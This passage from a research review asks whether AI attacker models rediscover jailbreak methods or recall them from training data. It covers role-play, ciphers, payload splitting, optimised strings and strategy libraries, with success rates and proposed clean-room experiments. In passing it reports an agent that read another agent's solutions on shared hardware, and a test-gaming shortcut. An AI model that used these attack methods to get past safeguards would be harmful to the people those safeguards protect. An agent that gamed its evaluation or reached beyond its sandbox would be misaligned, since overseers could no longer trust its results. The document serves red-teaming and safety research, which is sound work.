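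Whether a model was "never shown" a method is a matter of degree, because general knowledge covers some methods more than others. A model that has read about impostors already knows most of the authority pretext, even if it has never seen a jailbreak. Payload splitting takes a further step. When people split up a task to hide its purpose, each helper sees only one part, but the target of a jailbreak has to put the parts together and so sees the whole. Encoding is further still from everyday deception. Speaking in code doesn't help someone get past a guard who understands the code, so the attacker has to suspect that the target's caution works less well in some formats than in others. Human experience offers almost no starting point for optimised token strings.

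Reinventing role-play without the jailbreak literature would therefore be much less impressive than reinventing encoding. It would also be hard to prevent by removing jailbreaks from the training data, because the data would still contain fables and accounts of impostors.

### What would count against each explanation?

If the target's weaknesses cause the convergence, attackers should change methods when the target changes. Claude v1.3 would have made a good test. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, it refused every role-play attack and even a harmless request in the same format, but automated payload splitting succeeded against it on 59% of the harmful prompts. Against GPT-4, the best role-play attack worked on 75% of them. An attacker that learns from its target should soon give up role-play against Claude v1.3 and keep it against GPT-4. If it kept role-play against both, habit or prior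 knowledge would be the better explanation.

Studies of trained attackers give mixed evidence on whether the target shapes an attacker's methods. Self-RedTeam's attacker used more tactics when its target adapted, which suggests that it does. But the four reasoning models in Hagendorff and colleagues' study relied heavily on flattery. Meincke and colleagues found that liking, the principle closest to flattery, raised compliance by only seven percentage points. The four models may therefore have been following human custom rather than using what worked best on their targets. The comparison is loose, because the studies used different models and the attackers' instructions had suggested persuasive strategies.

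General knowledge would be a poor explanation if attackers often converged on methods with no human precedent. RAILS found strings of this kind, but it is a search program with no human knowledge to draw on. General knowledge would also be a poor explanation if people kept independently finding an effective method that capable models never found. Anthropic's comparison of Anvil with human testers comes closest to testing this, but it sampled too few attacks to show that Anvil can't find the strategies that only humans found. OpenAI's comparison doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows that GPT-Red succeeded more often than people but not which methods were used.

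GPT-Red and participants in the prompt-injection contest behind OpenAI's comparison both arrived at the method of imitating the target's own reasoning. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of the 27 strategies the researchers identified, this one had the highest success rate, 4.3%, compared with about 3% for all attempts. It has no obvious precedent in human deception, because people can't insert text into one another's thoughts, so the targets' weaknesses seem a better explanation for the convergence. But the organisers gave each company the attacks on its own models, and outsiders can't tell whether any of those attacks reached GPT-Red's training data.

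The same contest shows how easily convergence can be overstated. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which covered 21 scenarios and nine models, and three of the other groups also had one author each. These four single-author groups are good evidence that models share weaknesses, but not that people independently found the same method. The researchers also warn that participants may have converged because they knew the same published techniques.

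Prior knowledge of jailbreaks remains an alternative to both explanations. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), automated red-teamers "often repeat known attack strategies" or find new ones that don't work. This could happen because only the known strategies work, or because the attackers are repeating what they learned from the literature.

### Does convergence fade as safety training improves?

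If attackers converge because safety training has gaps, closing those gaps should make their methods less alike. Further training can close some of them. Researchers who studied the past-tense attack fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of it and found that the model could learn to resist it.

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that larger models alone would not solve the general problem, because competing objectives come from the training goal itself and each new ability, such as reading another cipher, can create a new gap. Xu and colleagues provide a partial test of this argument. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for five of their 13 attacks.

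| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | o1-mini (2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Qwen3 235B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer, which varies known templates | 92.5 | 9 | 1 | 56 |
| PAP, persuasion | 62.5 | 10 | 15 | 66 |
| ActorBreaker, multi-turn | 70 | 53 | 35.5 | 64.5 |
| ReNeLLM, a harmful request inside a harmless task | 83 | 68.5 | 79.5 | 81 |
| CipherChat, ciphers | 9.5 | 0.5 | 42.5 | 50 |
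| Average of all 13 attacks | 59.2 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 61.8 |

Old templates and persuasion became much less effective against o1-mini and Claude, but hiding the request inside another task still worked well. Ciphers worked far better on Claude 3.7 Sonnet than on GPT-3.5, as Wei and colleagues would have predicted for a more capable model. But they almost never worked on o1-mini, so more capable models don't always have this weakness. Progress also varied by developer. Qwen3 235B, one of the newest models compared, was about as vulnerable as GPT-3.5.

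Ciphers also appear in 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). Experienced red-teamers wrote most of the 28 while attacking deployed safeguards. Wei and colleagues had warned that a filter less capable than the model it protects may miss messages that the model can read, which would favour ciphers against systems with separate classifiers. However, the 28 aren't a representative sample of what still works, because the 2026 team chose jailbreaks that a fixed template can apply automatically, and this suits ciphers better than long conversations.

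Better safety training may fix the most widely shared weaknesses last. Dziemian and colleagues found 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in their contest, and these worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, never worked on Opus. The researchers infer that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental vulnerabilities. A simpler explanation is that an attack that beats the hardest target will usually beat easier ones too. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that transfer depends on the model family, its alignment and the type of conversation, as well as on size.

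Attackers may also turn to combinations as single methods stop working. Wei and colleagues' most elaborate combination succeeded on 94% of their 32 prompts against GPT-4, more than any single method. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, one technique worked in one of seven harm categories against the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, and adding a second technique raised this to five. The test was small and covered only one model, and the paper doesn't report results for the other techniques on their own.

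Seven families can form 120 combinations of two or more, even ignoring order and wording. Two independent attackers are much less likely to choose the same combination than the same single family. If defences keep improving, attackers could therefore keep using the same families while their complete attacks look less and less alike.

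## Can recall from training data be told apart from reasoning?

Recall could also explain why attacker models converge on the same methods, because nearly every capable one was probably trained on text about jailbreaks. To rule out recall, researchers have to find out what was in an attacker's training data or control that data themselves.

### How much jailbreak text is in training data?

Much of the early jailbreak material was posted on forums. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) describes an analysis of 56,409 posts from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, in which DAN was the dominant jailbreak term by March 2023. Shen and colleagues note that another forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, attracted 12,800 members in six months. The jailbreak prompts in their collection came from 803 user accounts, and from September 2023 about three quarters of the new prompts appeared on prompt-sharing websites. A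 developer that gathers training text from the public web could easily collect text from these forums and sites, but is less likely to have the prompts from Discord, a chat platform whose servers require an invitation link.

Released chat logs also contain jailbreaks. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations, and released about 1.04 million of them. Seven well-known jailbreak prompts appear 9,845 times in the logs. DAN accounts for 2,337 of these, from 531 users. Many of the jailbreaks were exact copies of prompts circulating online. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains another million conversations, including jailbreaks that succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude.

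Developers put some of this material into fine-tuning data on purpose. *WildTeaming at Scale* drew on both sets of logs to create WildJailbreak, a public safety-training set of 262,000 prompts with responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of fully open models, lists the 2,268,468 prompts used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Of these, 41,100 came from WildJailbreak, 38,315 from another safety collection called WildGuardMix, and 83,054 from WildChat. WildJailbreak also includes direct and harmless requests, and most of WildChat is ordinary conversation, so not all of these prompts are jailbreaks. The developers had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning and answers for the safety prompts, so the new model learned from R1's reasoning about jailbreaks as well as from the jailbreaks themselves. That reasoning may have explained how some of them worked.

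Fine-tuning data can even include some of the jailbreak prompts used in tests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a similar public mixture. They found that it contained some of the benchmark prompts they had planned to use, so they had to drop those prompts.

The amount of jailbreak text in pretraining data is harder to estimate. There seems to be no published count for any open corpus, though a short search of arXiv could have missed one. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough ceiling. Its keyword filter, designed to catch general discussion of AI and hostile non-human minds, such as those in science fiction, flagged 9.3% of a large web corpus. Jailbreak text must be a small part of that, but it could still amount to millions of tokens. The 7-billion-parameter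 Olmo 3 model trained on about 6 trillion tokens. If one token in a million came from jailbreak text, the model would have trained on 6 million tokens of it, equivalent to about 10,800 prompts of the average length in Shen and colleagues' collection.

### What can membership inference show about a closed model?

Developers of closed models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer its contents. Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, usually from the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens. Training on a text tends to raise those probabilities.

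Tong, Sun and Nguyen (2026), in *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models*, give a formal definition. A model has seen a text x if its training data contains some text x′ for which

b(x, x′) = 1

where b is a rule for deciding whether two texts match. For jailbreaks, a lot depends on the choice of b. To find out whether a model has seen the DAN prompt, b can look for nearly identical wording. To find out whether it has met role-play as a jailbreak, b would have to recognise any text that explains the idea, in whatever words. Tong and colleagues list paraphrased texts and texts that occur only rarely among the hardest to detect.

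Even exact copies are hard to detect if the model saw them only once. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested this by repeating the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for a small open model, OLMo 2 1B. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert into the training data. The developer's original run, which used the same data in the same order apart from these insertions, served as the control. For each document d, they calculated the gain

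τ(d) = L_treated(d) − L_control(d)

where L is the average log-probability that a model gives to each token. Training on a document raised its gain on average, but individual gains varied widely. For new documents that the model had seen once, a test based on the gain identified only 3.8% when the researchers allowed it to flag 1% of unseen documents by mistake. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of document identified 31.4%. Both tests used a nearly perfect control, which no outsider has for a closed model. Methods without a comparison model did little better than chance.

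Repetition makes a text much easier to detect. In the same experiment, the test began to identify most documents once the model had been trained on them between four and eight times. The DAN prompt, which many users copied, should therefore be easier to detect than the blog post on gradual escalation.

Researchers can also test whether a model trained on a collection of texts by examining the texts together. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting such training at the usual 5% significance level. The test could work for a collection of jailbreaks, but researchers would need similar texts that the model had certainly not seen and a very similar comparison model. They would need 87 pairs if the comparison model were an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

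Those similar texts would be hard to find. One option is to compare jailbreaks posted before and after the model's training ended, but jailbreaks change over time, so the two groups would differ in other ways too. Banaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple classifiers beat published membership tests on several benchmarks without querying the model, apparently by detecting such differences.

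Training on related texts also makes an unseen text less surprising to a model. In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers that the researchers had not inserted still gained 0.042 per token, because the model had trained on other inserted papers. Inserting a paper added only another 0.023 on average. A model trained on many versions of DAN might similarly assign a high probability to a new version, so a high probability wouldn't show that it had trained on that version.

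Closed models are harder to test, because many providers don't release the token probabilities that most methods need. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) presents a method that needs only text generated by the model, and compares its wording with the suspected document. The paper applies the method to closed OpenAI models, and reports that on open models it performed about as well as methods that use probabilities. The method could plausibly show that a closed model has memorised the DAN prompt. But it is poorly suited to detecting whether the model has read about an idea, because two explanations of role-play may have no phrases in common.

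Membership inference is better at confirming exposure than at ruling it out. A clean-room test has to rule out exposure, and a negative result from a membership inference test that misses most training documents is weak evidence that the model never saw the method. A positive result wouldn't prove recall either, because a model could have read about payload splitting as a jailbreak and still have worked it out from what it knew about malware.

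### A worked example with role-play

Suppose a researcher thinks that recall and derivation are equally likely to explain a model's use of role-play. Under recall, the model uses role-play only because it has read about it as a jailbreak. Under derivation, it would have come up with role-play anyway. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the researcher sees the model use role-play:

odds of derivation after = odds before × P(role-play | derivation) / P(role-play | recall)

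The probabilities below are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

| Attacker | P(role-play \| recall) | P(role-play \| derivation) | Belief in derivation after seeing role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on jailbreak texts | 0.95 | 0.85 | 47% |
| Trained on filtered text | 0.10 | 0.70 | 88% |
| Trained on filtered text, but the filter missed a lot | 0.40 | 0.70 | 64% |
| Trained on filtered text, with an unreliable judge | 0.37 | 0.79 | 68% |

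The exposed attacker would probably use role-play whether it was recalling the method or reasoning its way to it, so seeing it do so barely changes the researcher's belief, which falls from 50% to 47%. Running the same attacker a thousand times wouldn't help much, because every run draws on the same training data.

The filtered attacker is much more informative because the two explanations predict different results. If the attacker uses role-play, the researcher's belief in derivation rises to about 88%. If it doesn't, that belief falls to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.90), or 25%.

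The last two rows show how the test can lose much of its value. If the filter misses many jailbreak texts, the attacker may still recall role-play. The unreliable judge mislabels 30% of the attacks without role-play as containing it. This raises the first probability from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37, and the second from 0.70 to 0.79.

If the name of a published jailbreak, such as DAN, appears in the attacker's scratchpad, that is good evidence of recall. A scratchpad in which the model works towards role-play step by step is weaker evidence of derivation, because a model that already knows an answer can also write out a plausible route to it. The scratchpad would be more convincing if it showed the attacker changing its idea after the target did something unexpected.

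### When the judge has a fixed list

A judge in a real study could make the same mistakes as the one in the example, especially if the study supplies the categories in advance. The researchers behind *WildTeaming at Scale* listed 35 tactics after reading about 200 prompts, then asked GPT-4 to look for both these tactics and new ones. If a later study let its judge choose only from the 35 tactics, the judge would have to put a new attack family in the nearest existing category, and the study would then report that the attacker had rediscovered a known method.

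A judge can also find known tactics in text that barely contains any. *WildTeaming* applied its procedure to 500 prompts from HH-RLHF, an older safety-training set, and GPT-4 found an average of 1.77 tactics per prompt, compared with 4.64 for attacks by PAIR. *WildTeaming* describes HH-RLHF as not adversarial enough, so some of the 1.77 may be ordinary features of a question that happen to fit a tactic's definition. Others may be real, because HH-RLHF includes people's attempts to provoke a model.

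Long lists make this problem worse. Suppose a judge checks each of 35 tactics separately and wrongly reports each one 5% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will report at least one tactic in about 83% of texts that contain none (1 − 0.95³⁵).

Open coding would help raters identify attack families that haven't been published. They describe each attack in their own words before they see the list of published families, group similar descriptions, and only then compare their groups with the list. Raters who know the jailbreak literature may still see what they expect, so it would be useful to include some who don't know it.

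The raters should also work blind, without knowing which model wrote an attack or what result the researchers expect. Chang and colleagues provide a good example, though they were labelling refusals instead of attack families. Two of them separately labelled 1,200 responses without seeing the automated judge's labels, the model's identity or each other's answers. They resolved their disagreements before comparing their labels with the judge's. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65. Kappa is

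κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Whether a model refused is a fairly simple question, so raters would probably agree less about which family an attack belongs to.

A study also needs a chance baseline. Researchers can mix the attacks with comparison texts, such as harmless prompts of similar length, and have the same raters label everything. If the raters find role-play in 60% of the attacks and 25% of the harmless prompts, much of the 60% may be due to a broad definition of role-play.

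### Testing a model on methods newer than its training data

A model can't recall a method that people invented after its training ended. Gopher is an existing case, but it reasoned too poorly to be a good test of whether models can derive methods themselves. Researchers could instead take a capable model whose training data is fixed, collect many of its attacks, and wait for other people to publish new attack families. If blind raters later found one of those families among the collected attacks, the model couldn't have learned it from the publication. Collecting the attacks in advance would also prevent anyone from steering the model towards the new method.

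It would still be difficult to show that the model had never encountered the idea. A paper's publication date isn't enough to establish this, as gradual escalation shows. A developer's red team may also have found the method and added examples to the fine-tuning data without publishing them.

New methods are also likely to be less obvious than older ones such as role-play, because people probably found the easy ones first. If an attacker failed to find a method published in 2026, that would be only weak evidence about whether it could have reinvented role-play.

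### Removing jailbreaks from the training data

Filtering the training data makes it possible to test the older families too. A researcher can train one model on ordinary data and another on the same data without the jailbreak texts, then compare their attacks. A short search of arXiv found no study that used a jailbreak-filtered model as an attacker, but researchers have tried the general approach on other subjects.

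The best template for such a test is *Deep Ignorance* (2026), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep models from learning about biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter flagged documents that contained at least two words from a blocklist. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of those in the main stage of pretraining. In a weaker version, a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage, and the researchers kept those it labeled harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

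The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions about biology related to biological threats. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

However, the filtered models did well on an open-book version of the test, where the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A filtered attacker could therefore learn a jailbreak method during the run, from its instructions or a web search. The target could also reveal a method, for instance by saying in a refusal that it won't answer even as a fictional character. Researchers would have to check the target's replies for such hints and note when each one appeared.

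Results for biology may not carry over to jailbreaks. O'Brien and colleagues studied models of only one size, didn't train them to follow instructions, and relied on multiple-choice questions. They also found that filtering seems to work less well for some kinds of content. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity.

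Jailbreaking draws on both specific knowledge, such as the wording of DAN or the fact that a particular encoding once worked, and the general ability to pretend. Filtering the training data could probably remove the specific knowledge but not the general ability. The test can still work, because a model that uses general knowledge to derive a method is reasoning, not recalling the method.

Researchers would need to confirm that the filter had worked. They could quiz the model on the names, histories and mechanisms of published jailbreaks, as O'Brien and colleagues tested theirs on biology. Only a model that failed the quiz would be suitable for the test, and if it still used role-play against a target, that would be good evidence that it had derived the method.

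Tice and colleagues have trained models that come close to what is needed. They used the same size of model as O'Brien and colleagues but removed discussion of AI from the training data, to test whether reading about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. On one set of test questions, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. The filter should also have removed most text about jailbreaks, since such text nearly always mentions AI.

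Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on a mixture that included 150,000 safety examples, some of them from WildJailbreak. This gave the filtered model examples of attacks that the filter had probably removed, so the model could no longer serve as a clean-room attacker. The researchers have released their models, so the version from before fine-tuning could be a starting point. Someone would have to teach it to follow instructions and reason, using training data that contains no jailbreak examples and no text written by a model that knew about jailbreaks. Reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, like those in Olmo 3's training data, might restore the missing knowledge.

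Even then, the filter may have removed too much. An attacker model trained on little text about AI may lack basic information about what a chatbot is or why it refuses requests. If it failed to come up with role-play, that gap might be the reason, rather than the missing jailbreak literature. A better filter would remove texts about getting around a model's refusals and keep ordinary explanations of how chatbots work.

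Training data can be filtered more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removing tokens about medicine while trying to keep related knowledge of biology. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering was more effective in larger models. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

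Removing individual tokens from training data would suit jailbreaks because they often appear inside texts about something else, such as a news article that quotes part of DAN. Models can learn from small fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases in a few of its training documents, even though its developers had trained it on English documents. An attacker model might likewise learn the idea of role-play from a sentence or two that the filter missed.

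### Targets with invented defences

Researchers could also leave the attacker's knowledge of jailbreaks in place but make it useless, by building a target with a defence and a weakness that no published work describes. For example, they could train the target to keep the rules of an imaginary board game secret unless the user's message includes a sum for it to check. Before testing the attacker, they would make sure that the published attack families didn't work on the target. They could also give the attacker a clue, such as longer refusals whenever a message contained numbers.

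An attacker that depended on recall would probably try role-play, a research pretext and other known methods, then make no further progress. An attacker that could derive a method might notice the longer refusals, guess that numbers matter, and test the idea. Researchers could compare the attacker with a program that varied its messages at random for the same number of attempts. If the attacker found the weakness much sooner, blind search would be an unlikely explanation.

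Researchers can run this test on the most capable current models without retraining them or knowing what was in their data, and it involves no harmful information. But it would only show that a model can derive an attack in an artificial situation. A model that could have worked out role-play attacks by itself might still have learned them from Reddit. The result would also depend on how strong the clue was, so researchers should build several targets with weaknesses of varying difficulty.

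### Limiting reasoning without changing knowledge

If attacker models derive their methods by reasoning, they should find fewer when they can't reason at length. Hagendorff and colleagues' comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 is close to a test of this, but R1 had extra training and both attackers received suggested strategies. A better test would use the same model with its scratchpad on and off, or with several limits on the length of its reasoning, so that its weights, and therefore its knowledge, stayed the same.

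However, reasoning also helps an attacker use a method it learned in training. Without a scratchpad, a model might choose payload splitting but carry it out badly, and a test that counted only successful attacks would not detect that choice. Researchers could ask the attacker for a short plan and have the same second model carry out every plan. Blind raters would then judge the plans separately from the results.

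A model can still do some reasoning with the scratchpad turned off, because it does some computation as it produces each token. A strong model might derive a method as simple as role-play without writing anything down. So if its plans stayed the same with the scratchpad off, it could have either recalled them or easily derived them.

### Combining filtering and reasoning

Filtering training data and limiting reasoning would be more informative together than separately. In a two-by-two design, researchers would train attackers on filtered or unfiltered data and run each with and without a scratchpad. All attackers would get the same targets and instructions. Blind raters would measure how often each attack family appeared in the attackers' plans, compared with the chance baseline.

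| Unfiltered, with reasoning | Unfiltered, without reasoning | Filtered, with reasoning | Filtered, without reasoning | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | Rare | Rare | Recall |
| Common | Common | Common | Rare | The model can recall the family, or derive it by reasoning if it hasn't read about it |
| Common | Rare | Common | Rare | Derivation by reasoning, with little help from the literature |
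| Common | Rare | Rare | Rare | The model needs both the literature and reasoning to use the family |
| Common | Common | Common | Common | General knowledge is enough even without a scratchpad, or the filter failed |
| Rare | Rare | Rare | Rare | The family is hard to find, or the attackers are too weak |

If the knowledge quiz showed that the filtered model knew nothing about published jailbreaks, a failed filter would be an unlikely explanation for the fifth row. For the last row, researchers could describe the method in the prompt and see whether the attackers could then use it. If they still couldn't, the test would reveal little about whether they could have thought of the method themselves.

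Results may differ between families of jailbreak methods. Models trained on filtered data might well still use role-play and false pretexts, perhaps even without a scratchpad, so encoding and payload splitting would be more informative tests. If these models used those two methods only when they could reason, that would be the clearest evidence that models derive jailbreak methods.

The comparison of R1 and V3 roughly corresponds to the two unfiltered columns. R1 did much better, which is consistent with both the third and fourth rows. Only tests on filtered models could show whether R1's reasoning replaced knowledge of the literature or relied on it.

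Such an experiment would need several filtered and several unfiltered models, because a difference between just one of each could be due to chance in pretraining. Chang and colleagues trained 150 small models to find out how much chance affects which jailbreaks a model is vulnerable to. Patterns of vulnerability correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run, 0.811 between models pretrained separately on the same data, and 0.779 between models pretrained on different data. Chang and colleagues studied the models being attacked, so it isn't clear whether attacking models vary as much in the methods they choose.

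Three pretraining runs with the filter and three without would be a reasonable minimum. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so six would take about 120,000. The scratchpad comparison wouldn't need any more pretraining. But Tice and colleagues' models trained on less than a tenth as many tokens as the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, and might not reason well enough to derive any jailbreak methods. A model trained on as much data as Olmo 3 would be a better attacker, but would take roughly eleven times as much computing to train.

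## How much does access to published methods add, and what does secrecy gain?

Someone who finds a new jailbreak can't wait for six pretraining runs before deciding what to do with it. That decision depends on the uplift from publication and on the rediscovery rate. A few studies give a rough idea of the uplift. Security researchers have measured rediscovery rates for ordinary software vulnerabilities, but the rates for jailbreaks are mostly guesswork.

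### Adding seven human strategies to AutoDAN-Turbo

When Liu and colleagues added seven strategies from academic papers to AutoDAN-Turbo, its success rate against GPT-4 rose from 88.5% to 93.4%. The gain is only 4.9 points, or about 20 of the 400 test requests. But AutoDAN-Turbo had been failing on just 11.5% of the requests, so the new strategies eliminated about 43% of its failures.

The gain depended on when the researchers added the strategies. In the run that reached 93.4%, they waited until the system had gone 3,000 iterations without finding anything new. When they supplied the same seven strategies at the start, the rate rose only to 90.2%, a gain of about seven requests, which could be chance. Liu and colleagues think the late addition worked better because the system could combine the human strategies with its own. Consistent with this, the library ended up with 14 more strategies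 than usual after the late addition, compared with seven more after the early one.

The 43% also depends on the target. Against Llama-2-7B, adding the human strategies late raised the success rate by a similar amount, from 34.3% to 39.4%, but removed only about 8% of the failures. With a smaller attacker, Gemma 7B, the success rate against GPT-4 rose from 73.8% to 81.9%. However, the paper's main results show 83.8% for that attacker without any human strategies, and if that figure is right, the strategies didn't help.

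A published library could also greatly reduce the queries and computing that attacks need, even if it hardly changed how many eventually succeed. With a finished library, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 6.7 queries per successful jailbreak, compared with about 53 for PAIR. Building the library takes a lot of computing, but Liu and colleagues point out that loading an existing one avoids this.

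### A library of attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) measured the uplift from a different kind of knowledge. Its attackers are coding agents that write programs, and the programs search for optimised token strings. An agent proposes a program, tests it on a fixed computing budget, reads the result and tries again. In the main comparison, the strings had to make the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B produce ten randomly chosen tokens. The score is a loss,

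L = −Σ log p(tᵢ)

where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the i-th required token after everything before it. Lower is better, and zero means the model is certain to produce the required output.

Some agents started with code and results for 33 published methods. Others started with only Greedy Coordinate Gradient but had internet access. The table gives the best loss each agent reached.

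| Agent | One method plus internet | 33 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

The best of the published methods scored 3.78 with its original settings and 1.70 after automatic tuning. Opus beat the best untuned method without the library, but needed the library to beat the tuned one. GPT-5.5 without the library did worse than both. GPT-5.5's score of 1.06 excludes a shortcut that satisfied the test without producing a useful attack.

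Which agent benefited more depends on the measure. GPT-5.5's loss fell more in absolute terms, but Opus's fell by a larger factor, about 18 compared with less than six for GPT-5.5.

The library probably helped so much because it contained specialised algorithms. AutoDAN-Turbo, by contrast, uses ideas that fit in a sentence or two. Many of the ideas it generated itself are forms of persuasion, which a language model can learn from ordinary human writing, and several of the seven additions, such as ciphers and pictures made of text characters, are also easy to describe. A one-sentence description of an optimisation program is much less useful than its code, because small details affect how well the program runs and an agent without the code has to rediscover them by experiment.

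The two results use different scales, though. A success rate can't rise above 100%, so AutoDAN-Turbo had little room to improve against GPT-4. A large fall in loss also may not produce an equally large rise in successful attacks.

Both studies compare attackers that had some access to the literature with attackers that had more, so the total uplift from the literature could be larger than the measured difference. AutoDAN-Turbo's attacker and summariser models were released after all seven families were public. In *Claudini*, Opus found another published method online when it lacked the library. GPT-5.5 found that a Claude agent was using the same processors, read that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers then stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

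### New combinations, few new ideas

*Claudini* also found that most of the agents' improvements came from combining parts of published methods and tuning their settings. New ideas were rare, but the agents still improved on every earlier method. Against a safety filter that OpenAI released with open weights, the best new program succeeded on 80% of held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best existing one.

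The researchers suspect that their set-up discouraged originality, because an agent had to run a complete attack to test even a small idea. They regard the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same main idea, but they had started from the same library.

In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) found a similar pattern with readable jailbreaks. Their coding agent, also Claude Opus 4.6, edited a program that started with nine known techniques, including role-play, encoding and gradual escalation. They tested it against GPT-4.1, giving the agent three levels of freedom. Attacks succeeded 46% of the time late in the run when the agent could change only numerical settings. The rate was 64% when it could also add new techniques as written templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. In the last version,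 the agent added eight components, each combining two or more of the original techniques.

All three versions had the same nine published ideas, so the 33-point difference came from what the agent could do with them. Once a family of attacks is public, a capable agent can evidently get much better results from it than the published prompts do. Developing two complete sets of attacks this way cost only $116.

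*Claudini* released its attacks and code, arguing that the vulnerabilities exist regardless and that staying quiet only helps "the attackers who would find them anyway". For attack algorithms, the paper's own comparison is evidence against this argument, because agents without the library did much worse. The argument is more convincing for simple ideas such as role-play.

### Do stronger attackers need less help?

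In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) directly tested whether a list of strategies helps an attacker. Their attacker is a group of 16 agents that share notes. Each pair of agents can start with a strategy from a database, which the researchers filled by running the system against an older Gemini model. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts.

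| Attacker | No strategies | Prepared strategies | Strategies learned during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

The prepared strategies tripled the weaker attacker's success rate but barely changed the stronger one's. This suggests that such strategies help less as attackers improve. Argon did well without them, whereas the older reasoning models in Hagendorff and colleagues' study had apparently failed when given only an instruction.

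Both attackers benefited most from strategies they had learned during the test. Recent experience with the actual target evidently helped them more than a list of strategies that had worked on an older model.

These results may not fully apply to jailbreaks, because the attacks were prompt injections and the prepared strategies came from the system's own earlier runs, not from publications. Argon could also have learned similar strategies in training. In that case, the small gain from the database would reflect that training rather than an ability to work the strategies out independently.

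Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RedEvoAgent*, also found that specific experience helped more than general advice. Their attacker was GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, and it always had seven attack tools, most of them published methods. Across eight settings, general guidance written by people changed its score by −2.3 to +6.2 points and raised it by less than one point on average. Instructions based on the attacker's own earlier runs raised the score by 12.4 points on average.

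Part of that gain may have come from much stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the instructions for these settings. But the instructions also helped other weak attackers. One set raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 83.3% to 90.6%. Publishing a tested procedure for a particular target could therefore help a weak attacker much more than publishing a general idea.

Published human methods can still be useful against recent models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the most effective attack on Claude Fable 5.1 was PAP, which uses persuasion schemes that people had collected. PAP also used the fewest resources, because it doesn't refine its prompts. The study also tested TAP, a branching version of PAIR that does refine its prompts, and 364 of TAP's 670 successes against Fable 5.1 came at the first step. The initial choice of approach seems to have mattered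 more than long refinement. But the study didn't test how an attacker would do without the published schemes, so it doesn't measure how much access to them adds.

### How success depends on capability

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They removed refusals from 22 open-weight models by training them on about 1,500 harmful examples. These attackers used four published methods (PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo) against 29 targets. The researchers measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

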